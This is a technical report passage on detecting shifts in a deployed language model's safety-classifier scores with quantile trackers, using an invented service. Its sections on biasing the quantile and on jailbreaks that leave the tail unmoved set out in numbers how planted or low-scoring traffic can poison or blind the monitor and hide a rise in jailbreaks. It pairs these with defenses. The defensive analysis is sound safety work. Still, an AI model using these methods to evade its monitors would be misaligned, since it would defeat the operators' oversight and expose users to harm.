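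*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) applies a similar idea directly to safety classifiers. Its add-on uses a classifier's internal representations to estimate how likely each decision is to conflict with the operator's policy. It corrects decisions that are probably wrong, and a change in the estimates is a sign of shift. Across three classifiers and two datasets, it caught up to 81% of the unsafe content that the classifiers had missed. A shift that affects the internal representations could also make the estimates unreliable, so an operator would still want some labels.

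*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small number of human labels with another model's predictions. In one experiment, the method monitored a small medical language model while the questions gradually moved to another subject, and a general-purpose model supplied the predictions. The results agreed with those from the method's other tests, including those on images, where it outperformed the alternatives.

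A tail monitor needs few labels if reviewers read only conversations above a fixed score. In the invented service, 16% of the conversations above 7.08 are harmful, and this share rises to 28% if the jailbreak rate doubles. To detect an increase, an operator could keep a running number that starts at 1, multiply it by 1.72 for each harmful conversation that reviewers find and by 0.86 for each harmless one, and raise an alarm when it reaches 100. If the original share is known exactly and the reviewed conversations are a random sample of those above 7.08, the chance that the number ever reaches 100 without an increase in that share is at most 1%. After a doubling, the alarm would take about 110 reviews on average, or five and a half hours of reading. The students would not set it off, because their conversations are harmless and each would lower the number.

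## Can users bias the tracked quantile on purpose?

Yes, and raising the quantile takes far less traffic than lowering it. In the invented service, an adversary who supplies 0.05% of the traffic can raise the 0.999 quantile from 7.08 to about 8.0, as much as a fourfold increase in harmful conversations would. With 0.1%, they can raise it to any score they can get from the classifier. Lowering it by 0.12 takes 10% of the traffic. Nobody appears to have published a case of users doing this to a safety monitor, so these limits are calculated, and the evidence on attacks and defenses comes from related systems.

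### How far a given share can move it

The contamination share ε is the fraction of the stream that an adversary controls. We call the adversary's conversations "planted" and all others "ordinary", including other people's jailbreak attempts.

If every planted score lies above the quantile, planted conversations take up ε of the tail, and ordinary ones have only 1 − τ − ε left. Ordinary traffic is a share 1 − ε of the stream, so the estimate settles at the quantile that ordinary traffic has at level

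1 − (1 − τ − ε)/(1 − ε) = τ/(1 − ε).

This level reaches 1 when ε = 1 − τ. At or above that share, the planted conversations fill the whole tail, and the quantile contains no information about other conversations. Statisticians call this share the breakdown point, which is 0.1% at τ = 0.999.

If every planted score lies below the quantile, the tail consists entirely of ordinary conversations and contains (1 − τ)/(1 − ε) of them, slightly more than the 1 − τ it would contain without planted scores. No other placement of the planted scores can push the quantile outside these two limits, even if the adversary knows exactly how the monitor works.

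| Planted share | Planted conversations per day | Quantile if they score high | Quantile if they score low |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.08 | 7.08 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 7.21 | 7.08 |
| 0.05% | 500 | 7.99 | 7.08 |
| 0.09% | 900 | 10.04 | 7.08 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | Anywhere higher | 7.08 |
| 10% | 111,000 | Anywhere higher | 6.96 |
| 50% | 1,000,000 | Anywhere higher | 6.30 |

Raising the quantile takes far fewer scores than lowering it because the tail is small. Adding 500 high scores pushes half of the ordinary scores out of a tail of 1,000, while adding 111,000 low scores enlarges the tail's share of ordinary traffic by only a ninth. An adversary needs 999 low scores to cancel one high score.

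A lower quantile is harder to manipulate. The same 500 conversations raise the 0.99 quantile by only 0.05, and planted conversations must make up about 1% of traffic before they can move it arbitrarily far. But it is also less sensitive to real changes, since a doubling of the harmful share moves it by just 0.016. Better statistics can't remove this conflict, because a monitor that reacts to 160 additional jailbreak attempts a day will also react to 160 planted conversations with the same scores.

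The limits apply to the adversary's share of the traffic that still affects the estimate, which may cover much less than a day. In the invented service, five hundred conversations are 0.05% of a day's traffic but 1.2% of an hour's, which is well above the breakdown point. If they all arrived in one hour with high enough scores, they could raise a tracker with η = 0.02 by about 9, and it would need at least eleven hours to come back down. A customer running a safety benchmark can cause the same shift without bad intent.

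### What each direction achieves

Raising the quantile is a poor way to hide from a monitor with a frozen reference, because a rise of 0.9 is more than twenty times the usual daily chance movement and sets off the alarm by itself. But the alarms themselves can do damage. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) describes attackers who send junk to cause so many false alarms that the operator turns the detector off. If each alarm leads to ten hours of reading, a few hundred junk conversations a day could exhaust a small team.

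If the baseline adapts, an adversary can push the quantile up gradually to hide a later increase in jailbreak attempts. Suppose the operator compares each day's quantile with that of the previous seven days and raises an alarm at a difference of 0.15. Those seven days are on average four days old, so the adversary can raise the baseline by nearly 0.04 a day before the average difference reaches the alarm threshold. Chance variation lowers the safe rate, but even at half that rate the baseline rises by 0.21 in eleven days. The adversary can then replace the 160 planted conversations with 160 real jailbreak attempts, which doubles the harmful share overnight without moving the quantile.

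A frozen reference limits the total rise to about 0.15, however slowly the adversary goes, while a rolling reference limits only the speed of the rise. Planting helps only an attacker who needs the real attempts to come suddenly, because a patient attacker could increase the real attempts at the same pace and get past the rolling comparison without planting anything.

Biasing the tracked quantile does more harm if the quantile also sets the blocking threshold, as it does when an operator keeps the share of blocked conversations constant. If the service blocks everything above the 0.999 quantile, 500 planted conversations a day raise the threshold to 8.0. The service then blocks half as many ordinary conversations as before, and a jailbreak attempt that scores 7.5 gets through.

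An adversary can hide a rise in harmful conversations by adding low-scoring ones, which lower the tracked quantile. In the invented service, cancelling the effect of a doubled harmful share would take about 160,000 extra low-scoring conversations a day, or 16% more traffic. That would cost money and show up in the usage figures. It also wouldn't change a plain daily count of conversations scoring above 9. The extra conversations would dilute counts per batch of 40,000, but those counts are less affected by daily cycles, so it makes sense to keep both kinds of count.

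### How much one score can do

Estimators with the same long-run limits can respond very differently to a single extreme score. A planted conversation raises the constant-step tracker by at most η, whether it scores 8 or 800. In a sliding window, one new score moves the quantile by about one rank. In the invented service, with 120,000 scores in the window, that is a move of roughly 0.01, compared with 0.02 for the matching tracker.

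The exponentially weighted tracker has no such protection, because its steps grow with the distance between the score and the estimate. Suppose its constant λ is about 0.015, so that an average exceedance moves it about as far as the constant-step tracker moves with η = 0.02. A planted score of 12 then raises the estimate by 0.075. A score of 30 raises it by 0.35, as much as 18 exceedances would raise the constant-step tracker's estimate. The tracker corrects for larger distances too slowly to prevent this.

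DUMIQE has a milder form of the problem. Its steps are proportional to the current estimate, so each planted exceedance makes the next step slightly larger, and a long run of them raises the estimate at a growing rate.

Capping the scores restores a limit on how far one conversation can move the tracker. With a cap of 15, no conversation can raise the exponentially weighted tracker by more than about 0.12 from its normal position. The cap has no downside at the 0.999 level, because the quantile there is near 7, well below the cap.

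### Attackers who can see the estimate

The constant-step tracker guarantees that almost exactly 0.1% of conversations will exceed it in the long run, even if an adversary chooses every score. The guarantee doesn't limit how many of those conversations are planted. With 500 planted conversations a day, 0.1% of all conversations still exceed the tracker, but half of the ones that exceed it are planted.

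*Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger guarantee against adversaries who react to past thresholds. Its method keeps the share of scores above the threshold close to its target within each of several groups chosen in advance, even if the groups overlap. An operator could make long-established accounts one group, and the guarantee would hold for them whatever new accounts sent. However, the error shrinks only like 1/√n for a group with n conversations. Even ignoring constants, a group needs about 100 million conversations before the error falls to 0.0001, a tenth of the 0.001 share expected above the 0.999 quantile.

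The guarantee does fail if the tracker receives false reports of which scores exceeded it. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, study this case, which could arise through faulty logging as well as sabotage. Let G₊ be the number of ordinary scores falsely reported as exceedances among T conversations, and G₋ the number of exceedances falsely reported as ordinary. The share of true exceedances then differs from 1 − τ by at most

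(B + η)/(ηT) + |G₊ − G₋|/T + max((1 − τ)G₋, τG₊)/T,

where scores lie between 0 and B. The first term is the old guarantee. The second arises because the two kinds of error push in opposite directions and cancel only if they are equally common, and the third allows for the tracker drifting out of its normal range.

Random errors also push the estimate up, because for each exceedance that could be missed, there are 999 ordinary scores that could be misreported as exceedances. If one report in 2,000 is wrong, the tracker receives about 500 false exceedances per million conversations and settles near 8.0, just as it does with 500 planted ones. Wang and colleagues found that random errors made thresholds too high in an image-classification test. One of their remedies is to ignore any report that must be false, such as an exceedance when the threshold is already above the highest possible score.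 In the invented service, this would stop the estimate from rising beyond the highest possible score, but it would not prevent a shift from 7 to 8.

A tracker that uses only "above" or "below" answers has another weakness. Meister and Nietert (2021), in *Learning with Comparison Feedback*, prove that an adversary can mislead any deterministic algorithm of this kind when it estimates the median of a whole stream. The adversary predicts each threshold and prepares two streams, one of low numbers and one of high numbers, so that at each step both numbers fall on the same side of the threshold. The algorithm gets identical answers from both streams and gives the same estimate, which must be wrong for at least one of them by more than 1/32 in rank. Comparing each number with a randomly drawn threshold defeats this attack but needs many more observations.

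This adversary chooses every score in the stream, so the result doesn't apply to someone who contributes only 0.05% of them. On average, such a person can't push the tracker past the level τ/(1 − ε), whatever scores they choose. Seeing the estimate mainly helps them avoid notice, because they can place their scores just above it, which raises the tracker without changing the count above 9. An operator who stores the scores can also compute the exact quantile of a recent window and compare it with the tracker.

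Exact computation removes another risk. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, show how to mislead an algorithm that stores a random sample of the stream. The attacker begins in the middle of the range, then moves up whenever the algorithm keeps a number and down whenever it doesn't. The sample ends up containing exactly the smallest numbers in the stream. The attack needs numbers with an unrealistic number of digits, and a large enough sample defeats it. For a stream with |U| possible values, a sample of

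2(ln|U| + ln(2/δ))/r²

gets every quantile right to within a rank error r with probability 1 − δ, even if the attacker sees the sample throughout. With 32-bit scores and δ = 1%, this is about 550,000 for a rank error of 1%. For an error of a tenth of the 0.999 tail it is 5.5 billion, so the guarantee is no help there. But Ben-Eliezer and Yogev also point out that a deterministic algorithm that is correct on every fixed stream is automatically correct against an adaptive attacker. A sliding window that keeps all the high scores is such an algorithm.

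*The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) surveys this field and distinguishes attackers who see only an algorithm's outputs from those who see its internal state. One defense it describes uses differential privacy, which adds enough noise to the outputs that they reveal little about the algorithm's random choices. A constant-step tracker makes no random choices, so an operator has only the estimate to hide.

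### Attacks on shared quantiles

The closest research on deliberate attacks against a quantile concerns federated conformal prediction, where a server estimates a common quantile from scores contributed by many clients, such as hospitals. Byzantine clients are those that may send anything. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (Lari, Arablouei and Werner, 2026) tests clients that report scores near zero, clients that report the highest possible score, and clients that add noise. The first two attacks have unequal effects, as the limits derived above show. If a fifth of all scores are false zeros, the estimated 0.9 quantile falls only to the honest clients' 0.875 quantile, but if a fifth are false maxima, it rises to the highest possible score.

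The defense compares the clients' histograms of scores and drops those least like the rest. It kept the error rate close to its target in tests on synthetic data and two public datasets. The server must know or estimate how many clients are malicious. *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* (2024) takes a similar approach and proves a limit on the remaining error that depends on the ratio of malicious to honest clients. The proof assumes malicious clients are the minority.

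The method has a more basic flaw for a safety monitor, because the accounts with the most unusual scores include the real attackers. A filter that drops those accounts removes the signal along with the contamination. An operator could reasonably use such a filter to clean a baseline, but not to clean the current traffic that the monitor compares with it.

### Poisoned baselines in network security

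Network anomaly detectors had this problem long before monitors for language models did. They learn what normal traffic looks like and flag whatever differs from it. Because normal traffic changes, they have to keep learning, so an attacker can train them to classify an attack as normal. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) evaluated this kind of poisoning against a detector based on principal component analysis, which summarizes the main patterns in the traffic, and developed a defense.

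Kloft and Laskov worked out exact limits for a simpler detector. It represents each web request as a point, averages the points it has accepted, and rejects any new point more than a distance r from that average. The attacker's best strategy is to place each new point at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the attack they want to get through.

How far planted points can move the detector's average depends on how many points it keeps. If it starts with n points and keeps every new one, i planted points move the average by at most ln(1 + i/n) times r. If it has a fixed memory of n points, they move it by i/n times r. Starting from 1,000 points, a move of 3r takes at least 19,000 planted points in the first case and 3,000 in the second. A fixed memory lets a detector follow genuine changes in the data but also makes it easier to poison. Constant rather than shrinking steps have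 the same effect on a tracker.

These figures assume that the attacker sends all the new traffic. If the attacker sends only a share ν of it, the average can move at most ν/(1 − ν) times r, however long the attack lasts. For 20 kinds of real web attack, the share needed to succeed ranged from about 5.5% to 15%. The formula was accurate for the only attack that Kloft and Laskov simulated at several shares. It predicted a minimum share of 15.2%, and the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

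By comparison, 0.1% of traffic would move this detector's average by only 0.001 times r, but it is enough to make a 0.999 quantile meaningless. The average is protected because the detector rejects distant points. A tail monitor can't do the same, because its purpose is to measure those points.

### Defenses and their costs

**Limits per account.** Without a limit, one account that sends 1,000 high-scoring conversations a day can make the 0.999 quantile meaningless. Suppose the invented service has 200,000 active accounts a day and the operator counts only one randomly chosen conversation from each. The same attack then takes 200 accounts. But the estimate is noisier because it uses a fifth of the data. Chance moves it by about 0.085 a day instead of 0.04, and a doubling of the harmful share moves it only about 2.5 times as far as chance does. An account that makes 160 jailbreak attempts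 in a day also counts at most once, so the operator needs a separate check for such accounts.

An attacker can weaken this defense by opening many accounts. The breakdown point is still 0.1%, but of accounts instead of conversations, and 100 accounts are enough to raise the quantile to about 8.0. That is far short of a majority, so the quantile would move even though the assumption behind the federated defenses holds. The limit helps more when accounts are harder to open, so it helps a lot if each one requires a payment card and very little if an email address is enough.

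Counting identical conversations only once stops the simplest attacks, but users can easily get around this by having a language model rephrase the prompt. Looser matching can catch rephrased copies, but it also removes conversations the operator wants to see. When a jailbreak spreads on a forum, hundreds of people paste in nearly the same text, and a monitor that counts their conversations as one will miss the spread. Removing duplicates only within each account is safer.

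**Frozen reference and rate limit.** A frozen reference caps the total rise, but harmless drift can also set off its alarm. The operator can also limit how fast the adapting baseline rises. At 0.005 a day, an adversary needs six weeks to raise the baseline by 0.21, and any faster rise in the live quantile opens a visible gap between the two. The limit also slows legitimate corrections. If a new version of the classifier raised all scores by 1.9, the baseline would take more than a year to catch up, so the operator would have to reset it by hand.

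**Freezing updates.** Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, and switching off learning if the detector starts rejecting too much harmless traffic. In their tests, a limit of 0.5% on such rejections was high enough to avoid needless interruptions. Switching off learning prevents a feedback loop in which the detector rejects harmless points, the attacker's share of the accepted points grows, and the baseline moves even faster. A tail monitor can do the equivalent by not updating its baseline while an alarm is open. However, an adversary can keep an alarm open for weeks so that the baseline goes out of date.

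**Hiding the estimate.** If the blocking threshold follows the tracker, each block or reply shows the user which side of the estimate their conversation fell on. Keeping the threshold separate from the tracker prevents this, because users can't see a monitor that runs in the background. Where the threshold has to adapt, the operator can make it less predictable by randomizing it. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) draws each threshold at random, with odds that depend on past results, and still approaches the target error rate against an adversary who reacts to earlier choices. Secrecy is a weak defense by itself, though. Kloft and Laskov assume, as is usual in computer security, that the attacker knows the whole system, and the limits on ε hold under that assumption.

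**Random audits.** Reading a random sample of exceedances is the most reliable check, because planted conversations can move the quantile but can't change what a reviewer finds in the other conversations. With 500 harmless planted conversations a day, the quantile rises by 0.9, but 160 of the 1,000 exceedances are still harmful. Half of the sample is planted conversations, which probably look obviously alike. If the adversary instead raises the baseline slowly and then replaces 160 planted conversations with real jailbreak attempts, the quantile doesn't change, but the number of harmful conversations in the sample doubles.

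The audit sample has to be random, and the operator should draw it only after the conversations have ended. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev prove that for a single question fixed in advance, such as what share of conversations is harmful, watching which items the sampler picks gives an attacker almost no advantage. The audit must also run on a schedule, not only after alarms, because the slow version of the attack never triggers one. A weekly audit that takes ten hours uses about a quarter of one reviewer's time.

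## Which harmful changes leave the tail unmoved?

A tail quantile can't reveal harmful conversations that the classifier scores as safe, however common they become, because they add nothing to the tail. Harmful conversations get low scores when an attacker tailors a jailbreak to the classifier, when the classifier goes out of date, or when software records a missing score as a low one. To find them, an operator needs information beyond the classifier's scores, such as a second classifier, the model's internal state or labels from reviewers.

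Suppose someone publishes a jailbreak for the invented service, and it produces 160 harmful conversations a day that score just like harmless ones. The number of harmful conversations rises from 200 to 360 a day, but the new ones add only about one exceedance a week, so the 0.999 quantile stays at 7.08. If the existing attackers also switch to the new jailbreak, their high scores disappear and the quantile falls to 6.91, a drop about four times the usual chance movement. Such a drop could mean that attackers have given up or that they have found a jailbreak the classifier misses, so an operator should investigate unexplained falls as well as rises.

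Blocking makes the problem worse, because if the service blocks every conversation that scores above 9, every successful jailbreak has scored 9 or lower. The most successful jailbreaks may be the hardest to see.

Attackers may still leave traces while they search for a jailbreak. In one of Leong's tests, a language model made 600 attempts to get 30 harmful prompts past the DeBERTa classifier. It saw the classifier's score after each attempt but succeeded with only one of the prompts. If someone made 600 attempts on the invented service in one day and all of them scored above 9, the 0.999 quantile would rise to about 8.3. But an attacker with a copy of the classifier can search in private, and people who later use the finished jailbreak leave no such trace.

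A small number of very serious conversations also moves the tail too little to detect. Five more high-scoring conversations a day raise the quantile by about 0.006, roughly a seventh of its usual random variation, even if all five are successful requests for help with a biological weapon.

### Prompts that fool the classifier

Leong tested whether a monitor can detect prompts that fool the classifier it tracks. Leong took 22 harmful prompts, altered so that DeBERTa scored them as safe, and placed them after 500 harmless prompts. Leong then ran the Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor on DeBERTa's scores 40 times, with different random seeds and two window lengths. The monitor missed the change in 38 of the 40 runs.

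The 40 runs reused the same 22 prompts, so they are much weaker evidence than 40 separate attacks. The failure clearly happened because 18 of the prompts scored about 0.01, as harmless prompts typically do. The test cut every text to 1,000 characters, which removed the alterations from the other four prompts, and DeBERTa scored those at 0.75 or higher. A tail monitor might have reacted to those four, but no monitor of DeBERTa's scores could have picked out the other 18.

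### Classifiers that go out of date

A classifier can also start missing jailbreaks even if nobody targets it, because the jailbreaks in circulation change. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

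A decline of this size would hardly show in the tail. If the invented service's classifier missed the same share of the harmful conversations it now scores highly, about 8 of the 160 would drop out of the tail each day. The 0.999 quantile would fall by 0.01, which is a quarter of the amount it usually moves by chance from day to day.

Regular retraining prevented most of the decline. Each week, the researchers trained the next detector on new prompts labeled by the current one. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%, as low as when humans had labeled every prompt.

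Self-labeling works only if the first detector is good and attacks change slowly. When it started with one week of human labels instead of a month, the self-trained detector missed 2.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, while a detector that was never retrained missed 2.0%. For two kinds of automated attack that were absent from its training data, the self-trained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that got harmful replies.

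Live traffic may well change faster than this dataset. The researchers simulated most of its jailbreak use by drawing jailbreaks at random from a website that ranked them, with odds that depended on users' votes. They also left out multi-turn attacks and attacks that work for only one harmful request, and assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector.

After a classifier is retrained, the usual correction subtracts the difference between the old and new classifiers' quantiles on the same traffic. This can hide jailbreaks that only the new classifier detects. Suppose the new classifier scores the 160 hidden jailbreaks above 9, so its 0.999 quantile is 7.29 instead of 7.08. Subtracting the difference removes the increase caused by detecting them. The operator should first read the conversations that reach the top thousandth only under the new classifier. Rescoring stored traffic from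 earlier weeks would then show when the jailbreak began to spread.

### Updates to the main model

An update to the main model can ruin a probe that depends on its activations. Sahoo and colleagues simulated such updates using 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic. They trained a simple classifier on the comments' embeddings, each a list of about a thousand numbers taken from a language model. They then added noise to the embeddings and measured the AUC, the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one.

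The classifier's AUC fell from 85% to 50%, no better than guessing, while its mean confidence fell by only 14%. It made 72% of its errors with confidence above 0.8, so an operator who watched only mean confidence could easily miss the failure.

The simulated change was larger than the paper describes. The paper's formula adds separate noise to each of the embedding's 896 numbers, so the total noise is about 60% as long as the embedding and turns it by about 30 degrees. The paper describes the noise as 2% of the embedding's length, which would turn it by about 1 degree.

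The paper also reports a similar collapse after adding one fixed vector to every embedding. This is puzzling because, for this type of classifier, adding the same vector should move all scores by nearly the same amount and leave their order almost unchanged. Sahoo and colleagues list the size of the drift in real updates as unknown, so the experiment doesn't show how often updates break probes.

A tail monitor would probably detect a collapse like this one. Nearly all live conversations are harmless, and a classifier that guesses with high confidence would give many of them high scores, so the tail would jump. But an operator who expects a jump after an update may restart the monitor with a new reference. The chart would then look normal, but because the classifier scores harmful conversations no higher than harmless ones, even a tenfold increase in harmful conversations wouldn't move the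 quantile. Before restarting, the operator should check that a stored set of known harmful conversations still scores higher than a set of harmless ones.

### Missing scores

Sometimes a classifier returns no score, and the software fills in a default value. Leong found this with reasoning models, which write hidden reasoning before they answer. When output was capped at 16 tokens, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro used all of them on hidden reasoning and returned no valid score for any of 100 prompts. With a cap of 500 tokens, they returned valid scores for 99 or 100 of the prompts.

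Leong's software recorded an empty reply as 1.0, the most harmful score. This largely explains why 12 of 31 models at first seemed to rate every prompt as dangerous. Software with the opposite default would record every failure as a safe conversation, and the operator would see unusually few scores in the tail.

Failures may also be more common for harmful prompts. With a cap of 80 tokens, o3 returned a valid score for only 13% of harmful prompts with added text, while Leong's fitted curve gives a rate above 99% for simple harmless prompts. The harmful prompts were longer, so harmfulness may not be the cause. If the invented service lost 87% of its 160 high scores and recorded them as safe, only 21 would remain, and the quantile would fall to 6.93.

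If scoring fails for just 0.1% of conversations and the operator gives them the maximum score, they fill the entire tail and the 0.999 quantile stops responding to anything else. The operator should instead store missing scores as missing, leave them out of the quantile and set a separate alarm for how many there are.

### Disagreement between two classifiers

A prompt altered to fool one classifier often fails to fool another. The 22 altered prompts that DeBERTa scored as safe raised Llama Guard's average score from 0.05 to 0.78. Leong therefore tested whether a large difference between two classifiers' scores indicates an attack.

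In this larger test, DeBERTa scored 49 of 100 altered prompts as safe. Disagreement with Llama Guard flagged 37 of them. When the prompts had random alterations of the same length, it flagged only 6 of 49, so the method wasn't simply flagging strange text. Text-Moderation, which has the same architecture as DeBERTa, flagged 46 when used as the second classifier.

False alarms are a serious obstacle to using this method on live traffic. Leong set the limit so that about 5% of clean prompts would exceed it, or 50,000 flags a day in the hypothetical service. If 160 hidden jailbreaks appeared each day and the method flagged them at the rate in the test, they would add about 120 flags, which is less than the roughly 220 by which the daily total varies by chance.

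A general language model can serve as a more selective second classifier. Leong counted a flag when the language model gave a score of at least 0.5 and DeBERTa gave a lower one. GPT-4o mini flagged 41 of the 49 prompts and wrongly flagged 7 of 1,000 harmless ones. At the reported price, a million such checks would cost about $33, though real conversations are usually longer than the test prompts and would cost more. The invented service would still get 7,000 false flags a day, far too many to read. But the hidden jailbreaks would add about 130 flags a day, and after about a week this increase would be clearly distinguishable from chance variation.

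An operator could also apply the quantile tracker to the difference between the two scores, so that it follows the conversations on which the classifiers disagree most. The value of this simple extension would depend on how many harmless conversations also produce large differences.

Disagreement between the classifiers can't expose a mistake that both make. When Leong gave an attacker full access to two related classifiers, the attacker fooled both on 6 of the 13 prompts that both had first scored as unsafe. Language can also cause shared mistakes. GPT-4o mini flagged only 31 of the 49 prompts after they were translated into Spanish. A request disguised well enough to look innocent to any reader would probably get past both classifiers in any language.

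### Testing what a prompt does

Piet and colleagues also built a monitor that doesn't need to recognize a jailbreak's wording. It takes prompts whose replies a moderation tool rates as harmful. For each one, a language model separates the harmful question from the surrounding text, and the monitor combines that text with ten other harmful questions. It then sends each combination to Mistral, a small language model. If the replies contain at least five different types of harm, the monitor classifies the original prompt as a jailbreak.

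This monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful replies, at a false positive rate of 1%. The self-trained detector was more accurate on familiar attacks. But on the two unfamiliar kinds of attack, this monitor caught 51% and 79% of the prompts that got harmful replies, while the self-trained detector caught 10% and 14%. This monitor also caught three quarters of the prompts that the self-trained detector missed and that got harmful replies.

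The monitor's blind spots are different from a classifier's. It never tests a jailbreak if the moderation tool classifies the reply as harmless, so an attacker can evade it by having the model disguise its answer. It also misses jailbreaks written for a single question, because they stop working when the question changes. At a false positive rate of 1%, it would raise 10,000 false alarms a day in the invented service. Piet and colleagues suggest using the monitor to flag possible new threats for human analysts, but a service of that size would need a stricter limit or a further check.

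### Tests on hidden states

The main model's hidden states, the activations it computes while reading a prompt, contain much more information than a single score. A two-sample test can compare the hidden states from a batch of recent prompts with those from a harmless reference batch. The test may find a difference even if a safety classifier gives both batches similar scores.

Leong ran such a test on the safety classifiers' internal representations. It detected the change in all 120 streams and raised false alarms in 0% to 10% of harmless windows, depending on the classifier. But the windows after each change contained only changed prompts, which is the easiest case to detect.

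*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, presented at an ICML workshop in 2026, develops a test for attacks mixed with harmless traffic. The test needs an attack-free reference sample but no examples of attacks. On a collection of jailbreaks for Llama 3, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. It also identifies which internal features differ, so an operator learns something about the attack.

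The main difficulty is still dilution. For standard tests of this kind, the measured difference shrinks in proportion to the attack's share of the batch, so detecting an attack that makes up 1% of a batch takes roughly 10,000 times as many prompts as detecting one that makes up all of it. In the invented service, the hidden jailbreaks are only 0.016% of traffic. Testing each account's conversations separately is more promising, because an attacker's prompts may make up most of what their account sends.

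*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) addresses the narrower question of whether a stream of attack prompts comes from a method the operator already knows. For each known method, the detector measures how unusual each prompt's hidden state would be and averages the results over the last ten prompts. It raises an alarm if even the best-matching method fits poorly three times in a row.

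The researchers tested eleven attack methods on four models, treating one method at a time as unknown. With false alarms capped at 1% in the calibration streams, the detector flagged 46% of switches to the unknown method. A version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream flagged 65%. In a separate test, they added the detectors to two existing filters that check prompts one by one. On their own, the filters stopped 30% and 40% of attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and adding the detectors raised these figures by 7 to 10 percentage points. This assumes that closer review stops every attack it receives.

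The version that averages over ten prompts tends to miss new methods that resemble a known one. Across the eleven methods, detection rate had a correlation of 0.98 with distance from the nearest known method. The streams also contained only attack prompts, so a live service would first need to separate attacks from ordinary conversations, and a jailbreak that the classifier scores as safe might never reach the detector.

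Attackers can target hidden states too. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that one existing hidden-state detector caught almost none of the prompts that attackers designed to evade it. Most of those prompts still got harmful replies.

### Monitors that use labels

A classifier can fail in a way that labels reveal but no summary of its scores does. Xin and colleagues trained their toxicity classifier on older comments from the Civil Comments collection and tested it on comments from 2017. The table shows how several of DriftGuard's measures changed.

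| Measure | Needs human labels | Change | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| General wording of comments | No | Distance of 0.0775 | No |
| Classifier's uncertainty | No | +0.0065 | No |
| Average toxicity score | No | −0.0007 | No |
| Share of comments classified as toxic | No | −0.0011 | No |
| Share of comments attacking people's identity | Yes | +0.0325 | Yes |
| Share of comments that are toxic but missed | Yes | +0.0123 | Yes |

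In Xin and colleagues' study, the classifier missed more toxic comments, but its average score and the share of comments it classified as toxic hardly changed. Only measures that relied on human labels raised an alarm. The study didn't track a high quantile of the scores, which might have changed even though the average hardly did.

In a second experiment, they trained the classifier on one collection of comments and tested it on DynaHate, a hate speech dataset written to be difficult for classifiers. This time the average score rose by 0.14, which triggered an alarm, and the share of comments that were toxic but missed rose by 0.13. The reported error rates imply that about 55% of the DynaHate comments were toxic, compared with roughly a fifth of the reference comments. The average score may therefore have risen mainly because toxic comments had become more common, a change that score monitors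 are good at detecting.

DriftGuard's measure of missed toxic comments was reliable because every comment in the experiments had a correct label. A live service would have to use substitutes, such as disagreement between models, which would miss some of the same conversations that the classifier misses.

Random review is the only one of these methods that selects conversations without any classifier, but it is slow. People reading 1,000 random conversations a day would probably take weeks to notice the 160 hidden jailbreaks. A language model grading 50,000 a day would reveal the increase within days, provided it recognizes the new jailbreak.
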